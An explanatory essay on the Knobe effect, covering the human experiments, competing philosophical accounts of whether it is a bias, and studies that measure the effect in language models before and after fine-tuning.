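# Do Human-Like Moral Biases in Language Models Count For or Against Their Moral Competence?

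## What is the Knobe effect, and what does it have to do with language models?

The Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, is people's tendency to call a bad side effect of an action intentional far more often than a good one, even when the agent cares about neither. A side effect here is an outcome that the agent foresees but does not aim at. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about what the effect means for more than twenty years. Some language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show the same pattern in their answers. Whether this counts for or against their moral competence depends on what the effect is in people and how the models acquired it.

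### The chairman stories

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) used two very short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment. He only wants as much profit as he can get, so he tells the vice-president to start the programme. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. The other story is almost word for word the same, except that the programme will help the environment. The chairman does not care about that either, and the environment benefits.

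Knobe randomly gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of the two stories and asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment. 82% of those who read about the harm said yes, compared with 23% of those who read about the help.

This is odd because judging whether someone acted intentionally seems to be a judgement about that person's mind, and as far as the stories tell us, the two chairmen think alike. Each knows what will happen to the environment, says he does not care, and acts only for profit. If "intentionally" described only the agent's state of mind, both stories should get the same answer. Philosophers had been debating whether side effects in general can be intentional. Alfred Mele had held that it is always wrong to call them intentional (he withdrew the claim after reading an early version of Knobe's paper), while Michael Bratman thought it sometimes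 right. Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had earlier concluded that people call an outcome intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about, but the answers from the park went against that conclusion.

A second experiment tested whether the result was specific to how people think about companies and pollution. In it, a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends a squad to the top. In one version he knows this will move the soldiers into the line of fire, and in the other he knows it will move them out of it. Among 42 people, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger in the first version, and 30% said he intentionally took them out of danger in the second. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful agents an average of 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this readiness to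 blame might explain the effect, though the explanation is still disputed. He also cautioned that some side effects people ordinarily call intentional might in fact be unintentional.

The effect concerns the word "intentionally", and it is much smaller when people are asked about the agent's intention. In a follow-up a year later, *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe split 63 people into four groups. Each group read either the harm story or the help story, and was asked either whether the chairman acted intentionally or whether it was his intention to harm or help the environment. For the harm story, 87% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 29% said that harming it was his intention. For the help story, the figures were 20% and 0%. The groups were small and no one answered both questions, but the 58-point gap for the harm story is hard to attribute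 to chance. Most people seem willing to say that a man did something intentionally without having had the intention of doing it. A researcher who asks a language model what the chairman intended is therefore asking a different question from whether he acted intentionally.

### How solid the effect is in people

The original experiment tested only 78 people in a park, but FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a public catalogue of replication attempts, lists two successful replications. In one of them, the large collaborative project Many Labs 2, the gap between the harm and help answers was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original.

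The best current estimate comes from Germany. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put a slightly shortened German version of the chairman stories into a long-running household survey of a random sample of the population. About half of the 2,295 respondents read each story. Of those who read the harm story, 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 92.5% of those who read the help story said the help was not intentional. The share calling the outcome intentional therefore differed by 83 percentage points between the stories, compared with 59 among the people in the park. No earlier study of the original stories had found a higher share calling the harm intentional.

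Respondents' personality made no difference to whether they saw the side effect as intentional, but the gap between harm and help was about 11 points wider among managers than among other people, and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and did not correct for how many they made. At one extreme, their statistical model predicts that 97% of native German women in managerial posts with no religious affiliation would call the harm intentional and 1% the help. At the other, it predicts 71% and 43% for first-generation immigrant men with a religious affiliation and young children. They conclude that no single explanation is likely to fit everyone. The "human answer" that researchers use as the yardstick for a language model is therefore an average over people who differ.

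Rasouli Manesh (2025), in *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, reports that the effect did not replicate at all. The study used sixteen new stories about an army colonel who chooses a battle plan. The colonel aims to survive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill the enemy, and the plan's side effect is a medal or a disgrace, either for him or for his comrades. A different group of 26 Iranian university students read each story, 416 students in all. Answers to seven of the stories ran against the Knobe effect, and the abstract states that the usual asymmetry appeared in none of the sixteen. Rasouli Manesh attributes the difference largely to culture.

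The study's design does not support such a strong conclusion. The statistical tests compared the students' answers with the percentages from the Manhattan park, 82% for harm and 23% for help, but did not compare harm with help among the students themselves. Answers can differ from those percentages and still be lopsided in the same direction. In half of the stories, the side effect falls on the colonel himself, who does not obviously wrong anyone by letting his own reputation be ruined. None of the students read the chairman stories, so the data can't separate the influence of the country from that of the plot. The study does suggest that the effect depends on the story and that the 82% and 23% figures do not hold universally. The evidence for the effect in the chairman stories themselves is about as good as evidence in psychology gets.

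### How a language model comes to have an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines the stages in which developers build a language model. They first gather an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then use it to train a neural network, a large web of connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text. Whenever the network gets one wrong, the training procedure adjusts the connections a little to improve the prediction. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the chairman story followed by a question, it may continue with "yes", "no", or another question, as if the text were a questionnaire.

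The developers then train the base model further to make it useful. They may train it on examples of the answers they want. They may also collect people's preferences among its outputs and reward it for the outputs that people like, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result is a fine-tuned model, which the public uses as an assistant.

Human judgements about the chairman could enter a model through the way people use the word "intentionally" in the training text, or through the answers people prefer during fine-tuning. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found a stronger Knobe effect in fine-tuned models than in the base models they came from.

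### Performance, competence and moral competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish a language model's performance from its competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent, and one who knows the material but panics performs badly. Similarly, a program that looked up every sum in a giant table of memorised answers would not be competent at addition, because it would fail at the first sum missing from the table.

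People usually worry that language models will pass tests without having the ability being tested, but models can also fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better English often gave worse results than checking which one it treated as more probable. Base models are especially prone to this kind of failure. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model may fail a test of whether it can keep track of another person's mistaken belief merely because it cannot reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings show that it can track the belief.

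These definitions need a standard of success. Nobody disputes the standard for the grammar of "every child has studied", but there is no agreed standard for the chairman case. Some philosophers think the people who call the harm intentional are right, and others think they are making a mistake. So even an almost perfect match with the human answers doesn't settle whether a model has done well.

Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence also requires producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, explains this distinction through the work of the philosopher Joshua May, who wrote a paper on it in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. A competent judge recognizes that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise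 party. The judge's verdict should not depend on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. May thinks that current AI systems lack this competence and that future ones might have it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a more demanding sense of moral competence, which also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current models are not competent in that sense. The Knobe effect could bear only on the thinner sense, since it shows just which features of a story affect a judgement. Even in the thinner sense, it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, which May and his co-authors call the facsimile problem.

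Judging that an act was intentional affects how much people blame the person who did it, though it isn't itself a moral judgment. In the German survey, readers of the harm story who thought the chairman had acted intentionally rated his blame at 5.3 out of 6, while those who thought he hadn't rated it at 3.7. Someone who regularly misjudged what people do intentionally would probably also misjudge how much to blame them.

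### Three readings of the same answers

Suppose that a language model reads the chairman stories and calls the harm intentional and the help unintentional, much as people do.

The model may share our concept of acting intentionally. On this reading, the concept is a moral one, and using it correctly depends partly on whether the outcome is good or bad, or breaks a norm. The harm to the environment, like the surprise party, should then change the answer. If the model has the same concept, its answer changes when it should and for the right reason. That makes the model morally competent in one small area, and its lopsided answers count in its favour.

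Or the model may only reproduce the pattern of the many human judgements in its training text about who did what on purpose, without the capacity that those judgements express in people. Such mimicry would count neither for nor against its competence. If a student copies a neighbour's answer, a correct answer doesn't show that the student knows the subject, and a wrong one doesn't show ignorance, because the student might have got it right alone.

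The remaining possibility is that the model has learned a human mistake. Suppose that whether someone acted intentionally depends only on that person's state of mind. Then the two chairmen deserve the same answer, and the harm to the environment is irrelevant. People who are swayed by it show a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from that standard, and the model has learned the same bias from training. This counts against its moral competence, because an irrelevant consideration affects a judgement on which blame depends.

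Surveying the model's answers can't show which of the three readings is right, because all three predict the same percentages. The mimicry reading is only about the model, and it could be true whether or not people are making a mistake. The other two can share the same account of what happens inside the model, which is that the badness of the outcome affects its judgement as it affects ours. They differ on whether the 82% in the park were right.

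## Is the Knobe effect a mistake in people, or part of what "intentionally" means?

Most philosophers and lawyers use a concept of intentional action under which the Knobe effect is a mistake. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, call it the clinical concept. To do something intentionally, a person must know that it will happen and want it, or at least favour it. How good or bad the result is makes no difference. By this standard neither chairman affects the environment intentionally, and the 82% in the park who said the chairman harmed it intentionally were wrong. Criminal law mostly follows the clinical concept. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn for their criminal law, treats causing harm on purpose as a more serious charge than causing it knowingly but not on purpose.

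Others think the majority is right and the clinical concept describes the ordinary word poorly. Still others doubt that the answers show what people believe, because the question may lead them to say something else.

### Morality as part of the concept

Knobe first suggested that blame might explain his results. He later came to think that moral considerations are part of our competence with the concept, and in 2009 he and the philosopher Dean Pettit proposed how this could work. They compared "intentionally" to "cold". We can call room-temperature coffee cold and room-temperature beer warm without being mistaken about temperature, because we expect coffee to be hot and beer to be chilled.

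Pettit and Knobe think we judge people's attitudes in the same way, on a scale that runs from strongly against an outcome to strongly in favour of it. We expect a decent person to be against harming the environment, so the default for harm lies towards the "against" end. The chairman's indifference is some way above that default, so he counts as having harmed the environment intentionally. We expect a decent person to be at least mildly in favour of helping the environment, so the same indifference falls below the default for help, and the help doesn't count as intentional. On this account, people apply the same rule to the same attitude in both cases and make no error in either.

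This would explain why the effect isn't limited to the word "intentionally". Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde list studies that found similar asymmetries in what people say an agent desired, knew and believed. But these findings don't favour Pettit and Knobe's explanation, since a wish to blame the chairman could also bias every judgement about his mind.

Readers' responses to Knobe's story about an unjust law are harder to explain by blame. The story is set in Nazi Germany, where a racial law helps the authorities to identify people and send them to concentration camps. An executive learns that a reorganisation will raise profits and also violate the law. He says he cares only about profit, not the law, and goes ahead. In the other version, the reorganisation fulfils the law's requirements. Most readers say that the executive violated the law intentionally in the first version, and most say that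 he did not fulfil it intentionally in the second. Yet breaking this law is better than fulfilling it, and readers have no reason to blame him for breaking it.

People in this case seem to respond to the breaking of a norm, even one they would reject if they thought about it, so blame can't be the whole explanation. The case is also a problem for the view that the concept of intentional action responds to what is really good or bad, because people should then give the opposite answers.

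The psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo, by contrast, argue that the concept of intentional action has no moral content, and that breaking a norm is evidence about the agent's mind. Most people follow most norms, so knowingly breaking one reveals more about what somebody wants than following one does. On this account, a reader who calls the harm intentional is reasoning sensibly about the chairman's attitude. People do seem to reason this way. According to *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015), a review of research on moral judgement, they tend to infer that somebody who expects to cause harm also wants to cause it. Readers may therefore attribute different attitudes to the two chairmen even though the stories describe them alike.

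That is probably only part of the explanation. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde cite work by Florian Cova and colleagues, who controlled for the desires, beliefs and other attitudes that readers attribute to the agent. The moral difference between the stories still had a direct effect on the answers.

### Blaming first

The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer and the psychologist Mark Alicke think that a wish to blame distorts judgements about what people do intentionally. On Alicke's account, people first react against the chairman who harms the environment, then exaggerate his control over the harm to justify blaming him. The chairman who helps the environment provokes no such reaction, so people don't exaggerate his control. This account reverses the usual picture of moral judgement, in which we work out how much control a person had and then decide how much to blame them.

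In some of his work, Nadelhoffer changed the people in a story instead of the outcome. He found that the moral character of the agent and the victim can affect whether readers think the agent foresaw a harm or caused it intentionally. It is hard to see how the victim's character could be part of what makes an act intentional.

If the effect is a bias, professional training might remove it. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde asked 36 French judges, with an average of almost 17 years' experience, to read both chairman stories. Of the judges, 86% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 11% said he helped it intentionally. By the standard of the clinical concept, they did no better than the people in the park. Each judge saw both stories, and 78% gave different answers to the two, so failing to notice the parallel is evidently not the only reason people answer differently. But defenders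 of the ordinary concept can reply that even experts share it, and Nadelhoffer and Alicke can reply that even experts are biased.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde therefore looked for a form of the effect that would be harder to defend. Another 32 judges read about a mayor who approves a new road and does not care about the environment. In one version, the building work temporarily disturbs some animals. In the other, the animals die and the damage is permanent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment was 3.33 for the temporary disturbance and 5.18 for the permanent damage. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that one might accept that whether I broke a vase intentionally depends on whether breaking it was bad, but it would be much stranger if it depended on how much the vase was worth.

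Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some readers saw no harm in the temporary disturbance. The judges would then have been comparing harm with no harm, which is close to the ordinary Knobe effect. When 80 German law students read the mayor story, their ratings averaged 4.20 for the temporary disturbance and 4.95 for the permanent damage. Without the five students who said the environment had not been harmed, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers then wrote four new stories in which somebody clearly suffers in both versions. In one, a hospital's drug trial causes patients to lose either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. The severity of the harm had no significant effect on whether 194 law students and 200 lay people thought it was intentional.

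This weakens the vase argument but doesn't refute it. Eighty lay people also read the mayor story, and their averages were 4.48 and 6.00. The gap remained when Prochownik and colleagues excluded the one person who saw no harm. The new stories also differed less in severity than they were meant to. Law students rated the milder harms at 5.4 out of 7 and the worse ones at 5.7, so a severity effect could easily go unnoticed. Pettit and Knobe could accept such an effect anyway, because we expect people to oppose worse harms more strongly, which makes indifference to a worse harm further from the default. But they would then have to admit that the value of the vase matters after all.

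Lawyers also disagree about the clinical concept more than its defenders suggest. Prochownik and colleagues point out that German criminal law recognises forms of intent that cover harm the agent foresaw but did not want.

### Saying more than one believes

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued in 2004 that people won't say "He didn't harm the environment intentionally" because it sounds like the start of an excuse. On their account, people who read the harm story may believe that the chairman did not act intentionally, but they say that he did because they don't want to excuse him. They feel no such pressure when they read the help story. If Adams and Steadman are right, people have the clinical concept and apply it correctly in thought, and the asymmetry is only in their answers.

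If Adams and Steadman are right, the effect should disappear once people have another way to condemn the chairman. Early attempts to make it disappear failed, but in 2021 the philosophers Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported that they had succeeded, which they attributed to offering a stronger condemnation. They asked readers of the harm story whether they agreed with a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but that he harmed it knowingly, is morally responsible and should be blamed. These readers tended to agree, about as much as readers of the help story agreed that he had not helped intentionally.

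But people can agree with a long statement without agreeing with every part of it. Critics of Lindauer and Southwood ran three experiments to separate the parts. In one, 67 people ranked four statements about the chairman, one for each combination of whether he harmed the environment intentionally and whether he was to blame. Of these people, 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed it intentionally and was to blame. Only 21% ranked first the statement that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally, although it condemned him just as firmly. In another experiment, 54 people rated whether the chairman was to blame before they rated whether he had acted intentionally. They still tended to call the harm intentional, even though they had already had a chance to condemn him. None of them agreed that he was to blame but denied that he had acted intentionally.

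In the remaining experiment, fifty people rated all four statements side by side. Half of them agreed that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, but also that he was to blame and did not harm it intentionally. Adams and Steadman can't easily explain this, since these people could have condemned him without contradicting themselves. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks that "intentionally" has one clear meaning. The word may have a narrow sense, which requires aiming at the outcome, and a wide sense, which requires only knowing about it. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski had earlier asked people to explain their answers about the chairman. People who said he did not act intentionally tended to mention his motives, while those who said he did tended to mention what he knew. Some of the disagreement about the chairman may be about which sense of the word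 to use.

Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle objected to asking people only whether the chairman acted intentionally, because a yes-or-no answer gives them no way to say that he acted knowingly. In 2010 they reported that when people could choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did, few described the harm as intentional, and that people distinguished between harming intentionally and harming knowingly.

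But people who choose one description as the best may still accept the others. Somebody who prefers "she sprinted" to "she ran" still thinks that she ran. The people who ranked the four statements could have chosen "knowingly but not intentionally", yet most preferred a statement that applied both words. The effect also appears when people answer on a scale, so a yes-or-no question may exaggerate it but doesn't create it. The French judges' average agreement that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment was 5.67 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for the claim that he intentionally helped it.

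### Emotion, brain damage and time to think

If a wish to blame distorts people's judgement, emotion is a likely source of that wish. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, concluded that emotion explains people's answers about harm but not those about help. In one experiment, 386 people rated how intentional the outcome was in the two chairman stories and in a third, in which the chairman knows that his plan will turn a product yellow. Readers had almost no emotional reaction to the colour. If emotion alone drove the ratings, they should have rated the yellow product as the least intentional outcome, but they rated it between the harm and the help. The strength of people's emotional reactions predicted their ratings only for the harm.

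Ngo and colleagues then scanned people's brains while they judged both versions of 40 stories. The analysis covered 16 people. The worse a harm made them feel, the more intentional they thought it was. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain associated with emotion, correlated with stronger feelings about the harms and higher ratings of how intentional they were. For helpful side effects, feelings made no difference, but people judged the behaviour less intentional the rarer they thought it was. The ratings were also more consistent with blame leading to judgements of intentional action than with the reverse.

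These are all correlations. Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, objected that when people are asked how a harm makes them feel, they may report disapproval without emotion, and that the amygdala also responds to things unrelated to emotion. So they tried to change people's emotions instead of just measuring them. In one study, 238 people wrote about either something that had made them extremely angry or going grocery shopping, then judged both chairman stories on a 21-point scale. The typical gap between harm and help was 16 points in the angry group and 17 in the other. Many people had already given the harm the highest possible rating, so anger had little room to raise it.

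Díaz and colleagues therefore tried again with stories that drew more moderate ratings, such as one about a city planner who fights pollution without caring that the plan will put people out of work. This time some of the 215 participants wrote about something funny. Neither anger nor amusement changed the ratings. In a separate study of 141 people, those more prone to anger were, if anything, less likely to call the chairman's harm intentional.

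These people may not have been very angry. In the first writing experiment, the median anger on a scale from 0 to 8 was 1 in the angry group and 0 among those who wrote about shopping. Anger left over from a memory is also different from anger at the chairman. So the results show that a little unrelated anger does not produce the effect, but strong anger at the agent might still add to it. In all three studies, people who held the agent more responsible for a harm also judged it more intentional. Díaz and colleagues think that a wish to blame may influence these judgments without any emotion behind it.

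Another way to test the role of emotion is to study patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead that is important for both emotion and moral judgement. An earlier study found a normal Knobe effect in such patients, but Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, found none. They gave 20 stories to 11 patients and 23 healthy people, who rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. The healthy group averaged 8.69 for harmful side effects and 6.18 for helpful ones. The patients averaged 6.98 and 6.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The patients could tell good outcomes from bad ones, but they reacted less emotionally, and their moral judgements took less account of how serious an outcome was. The earlier study used only two stories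 with yes-or-no answers, so it might not have detected that the effect was weaker in patients.

Eleven patients is a small sample, and their ratings still leaned slightly in the usual direction. Starita and colleagues describe the patients as more accurate than the healthy group, but this assumes that the clinical concept is correct. Even by that standard the patients did poorly, because they rated both harm and help above the middle of the scale, although by that standard the agents intended neither. Removing an influence on a judgement also doesn't show that the influence was a distortion. Someone who loses their colour vision can no longer use colour to pick out ripe tomatoes, even though colour is a good guide to ripeness.

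If the Knobe effect is a hasty mistake, more reflective people might show a smaller effect. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this in a study of 172 mostly young adults. People who described themselves as rational or open-minded thinkers judged harmful side effects to be less intentional, as did people who took longer to answer, with correlations between -0.32 and -0.41. The study found no similar pattern for helpful side effects.

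However, how well people solved logic problems did not significantly predict their ratings. Ngo and colleagues also did not confirm an earlier finding that people who do well on a test of reflective thinking show a weaker effect. A simpler explanation for the link with slow answers could be that people who are torn about a story take longer and then pick a number nearer the middle.

Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, interfered with reflection directly by giving people a second task while they judged the stories. A further study added a deadline. They expected distraction to raise the ratings for harmful side effects and lower those for helpful ones, and they report that it lowered the ratings for helpful ones in both studies. This fits the idea that thinking narrows the gap between harm and help, but it is awkward for the view that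 the gap is a hasty mistake. By the clinical concept, "not intentional" is the right answer for a helpful side effect, so distraction moved people's ratings closer to the right answer.

### Competence, performance and being right

Philosophers usually discuss whether the effect is part of the concept in terms of the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Iijima and Ota (2014), in *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts*, explain that in the chairman case the effect reflects competence if moral considerations help determine when the concept of acting intentionally applies, and is a performance error if they only interfere when people try to apply it.

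Children show the Knobe effect as young as four, as soon as they understand what it means not to care about a bad side effect. This suggests that the effect is part of the concept of intentional action as it naturally develops, rather than a habit children pick up from adults.

Another way is to look at autistic adults who have difficulty understanding other minds in complicated situations. Researchers have suggested that they rely on rules of thumb instead. They also show the Knobe effect, which would suggest that it comes from such rules and is not part of the core concept. Iijima and Ota regard the evidence as conflicting. Neither the evidence from children nor the evidence from autistic adults is strong, because four-year-olds also make systematic mistakes, and two groups can give the same answers for different reasons.

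Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde propose a more direct test: asking people what they think "intentionally" requires. If a judge who called the harm intentional also holds that nobody does something intentionally without wanting it, the judge has made a mistake by their own standard. If the judge thinks knowing about a harm is enough, the answer about the chairman was competent. Having people read the two stories together is a weaker version of this test, since it gives them a chance to notice an inconsistency and correct it, but most of the French judges kept their different answers.

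Iijima and Ota stress that even a clear result would not settle whether people are right. A seventeenth-century villager could be perfectly competent with the word "witch" and agree with all the neighbours about whom to call one, even though there were no witches. Psychologists can establish which concept people have, but we need a further argument to show that judgements made with that concept are true, or that anyone should rely on them.

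For "intentionally", that further argument depends on which question we are asking. If the question is what the English word means, ordinary speakers have a good deal of authority. When nearly all of them call the harm intentional, and still do after seeing both stories, it is hard to say what would make them wrong about their own word. But their usage can't decide whether a court should punish people on the basis of that word.

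The evidence counts most heavily against Adams and Steadman's explanation, because people still call the harm intentional when they have other ways to condemn the chairman. It is more evenly balanced between the other two explanations, that the concept of intentional action is partly moral and that people's answers reflect a wish to blame, because in almost all of these stories readers also want to blame the agent who breaks a norm. The unjust law case is one of the few exceptions.

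### What the pattern would mean in another speaker

For Pettit and Knobe, a child, a foreigner or a machine that calls the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional is using "intentionally" correctly, and a speaker who gives the same answer to both stories still has something to learn about the word. Someone who has fully learned it should also say that the executive violated the racial law intentionally.

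Uttich and Lombrozo would see the Knobe effect as a sensible inference about what the chairman wanted. They would expect it to weaken once the story left no doubt about his attitude, because the speaker would then learn nothing new from the broken norm.

If Nadelhoffer and Alicke are right, calling the harm intentional is a mistake, whoever does it. They think people make this mistake because they want to blame someone. A language model with no such desire should not make it independently, so a model that does must have picked it up elsewhere, perhaps from the human writing it was trained on.

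On Adams and Steadman's account, the answers are weaker evidence of the speaker's concept of intentional action than of how it expects an answer to sound. The speaker knows that denying intention can sound like an excuse, so we would expect it to stop calling the harm intentional once it can condemn the chairman in some other way. Guglielmo and Malle would want to see how the speaker answers when "knowingly" is an option before concluding anything about its concept.

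If "intentionally" has both a narrow and a wide sense, we would need to know which one the speaker had in mind for each story. Two speakers could agree on everything the chairman knew and wanted but still give opposite answers about him because they were using the word in different senses.

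## Do language models show the Knobe effect, and when in training does it appear?

By 2023, leading language models already called the chairman's harm intentional more often than his help, and most showed a larger gap than people do. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They ran each model 100 times, divided between the harm story and the help story. In each run the model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, then answered yes or no to whether he had acted intentionally. The instructions described the model as an artificial intelligence that responds to psychological scales, and asked for numbers without explanation.

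GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional every time and never called the help intentional. Llama 2 showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Almeida and colleagues measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the story makes no difference to the answer and 1 if it completely determines the answer. It was 1 for the first three models and 0.39 for Llama 2. Knobe's figures from the Manhattan park give about 0.59 and those from the German survey about 0.83, so the effect was weaker in Llama 2 than in people and stronger in the other three models.

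The order of the questions matters for Adams and Steadman's idea that people don't want to excuse the chairman. These models rated his blame before they were asked about intention, and three of them still called the harm intentional every time. A model's answers about intention also didn't depend closely on how much its blame and praise ratings differed between the two chairmen. Claude 2.1's ratings differed less than people's did, but its answers about intention differed as much as GPT-4's.

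### A hundred identical answers

A hundred identical answers are much less remarkable from a language model than from a hundred people. The model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one option at random. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw less random. An option's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature.

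A fairly strong preference in a model is enough to make nearly all its answers the same. Suppose "yes" scores 5 points more than "no". At a temperature of 1, "yes" is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as "no", so the model answers "yes" in 99.3% of runs. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 to get more varied answers, but in this example that would only lower the figure to 98.5%.

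Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran into this problem in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, when they put an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, through 14 psychology studies, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. For example, every run chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50, while people split about evenly. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste, politics and morality as if they had a correct answer.

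The chairman stories were among the six. Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, on a scale of seven options. It chose "a lot of blame" in all 520 runs with the harm story and "a lot of praise" in 99% of runs with the help story. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it still chose "a lot of blame" in 94% of runs with the harm story, but it chose "no praise" in 96% of runs with the help story. GPT-3.5 therefore showed a large gap between blame and praise only when the options were reversed.

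That should make us cautious about any result from a single format, however uniform the answers. But a preference for one position on the list doesn't explain the results of Almeida and colleagues, because it would have led a model to give the same answer to both stories, and three of their models gave opposite answers.

It is unclear why the answers vary so little. Almeida and colleagues suspect something in the architecture that the models share, but developers had also trained all four on human preferences, which could explain the lack of variation just as well. The models could still give varied answers. Gemini Pro's praise ratings for the helpful chairman varied more than people's did, even though it never answered that he helped intentionally.

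Running a model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) makes the same point about a set of 41,904 trials, which are repeated calls to a few models rather than independent samples. More runs give a more precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt. To learn whether language models in general show the Knobe effect, researchers need more models and more stories.

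### Before and after fine-tuning

All four models that Almeida and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned, so their results can't show when the effect appeared. Bianca Raimondi, Daniela Dalbagno and Maurizio Gabbrielli investigated this in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* by comparing the base and fine-tuned versions of three models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The number before the "B" is roughly how many billion adjustable numbers the model has.

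The study used 80 very short scenarios from Ngo and colleagues instead of the chairman stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one of them, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care at all about its effect on them. The model then answers, with a number from 0 to 10, whether Bill intentionally caused the death of babies.

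Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of participants in an earlier study of people. The researchers varied the temperature at random between 0.85 and 1.15. For each of the 283 rounds, they averaged the ratings of the 40 harmful side effects and, separately, those of the 40 helpful ones. They then averaged each set over all the rounds and subtracted:

Knobe effect = average rating for harmful side effects − average rating for helpful side effects

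For the fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, this difference is 9.92 − 6.09 = 3.83. A model that rated harm and help alike would score 0, and the maximum is 10.

The base versions of the three models scored between 0.06 and 0.51. After fine-tuning, Llama scored 1.60, Mistral 1.67 and Gemma 3.83. Raimondi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two smaller models and one larger one. The table shows the average ratings behind some of the results and includes a human comparison from an earlier experiment.

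| | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Knobe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B, fine-tuned | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
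| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

In both small models, fine-tuning raised the intentionality ratings for harmful and helpful side effects, but much more for harmful ones. In the largest model, it raised the rating for harm almost to the top of the scale and slightly lowered the one for help. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B rated even helpful side effects above the middle of the scale, so a large gap between the two ratings doesn't mean that a model rates the help as unintentional.

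Raimondi and colleagues suggest that larger models show a stronger effect because they are better at taking in abstract moral ideas. The Gemma models fit this pattern, with the effect rising from 3.08 to 3.83 to 6.07 as model size increases. But the Llama model with eight billion parameters scored slightly lower than the one with a billion, so the evidence for the claim comes from only one family of models.

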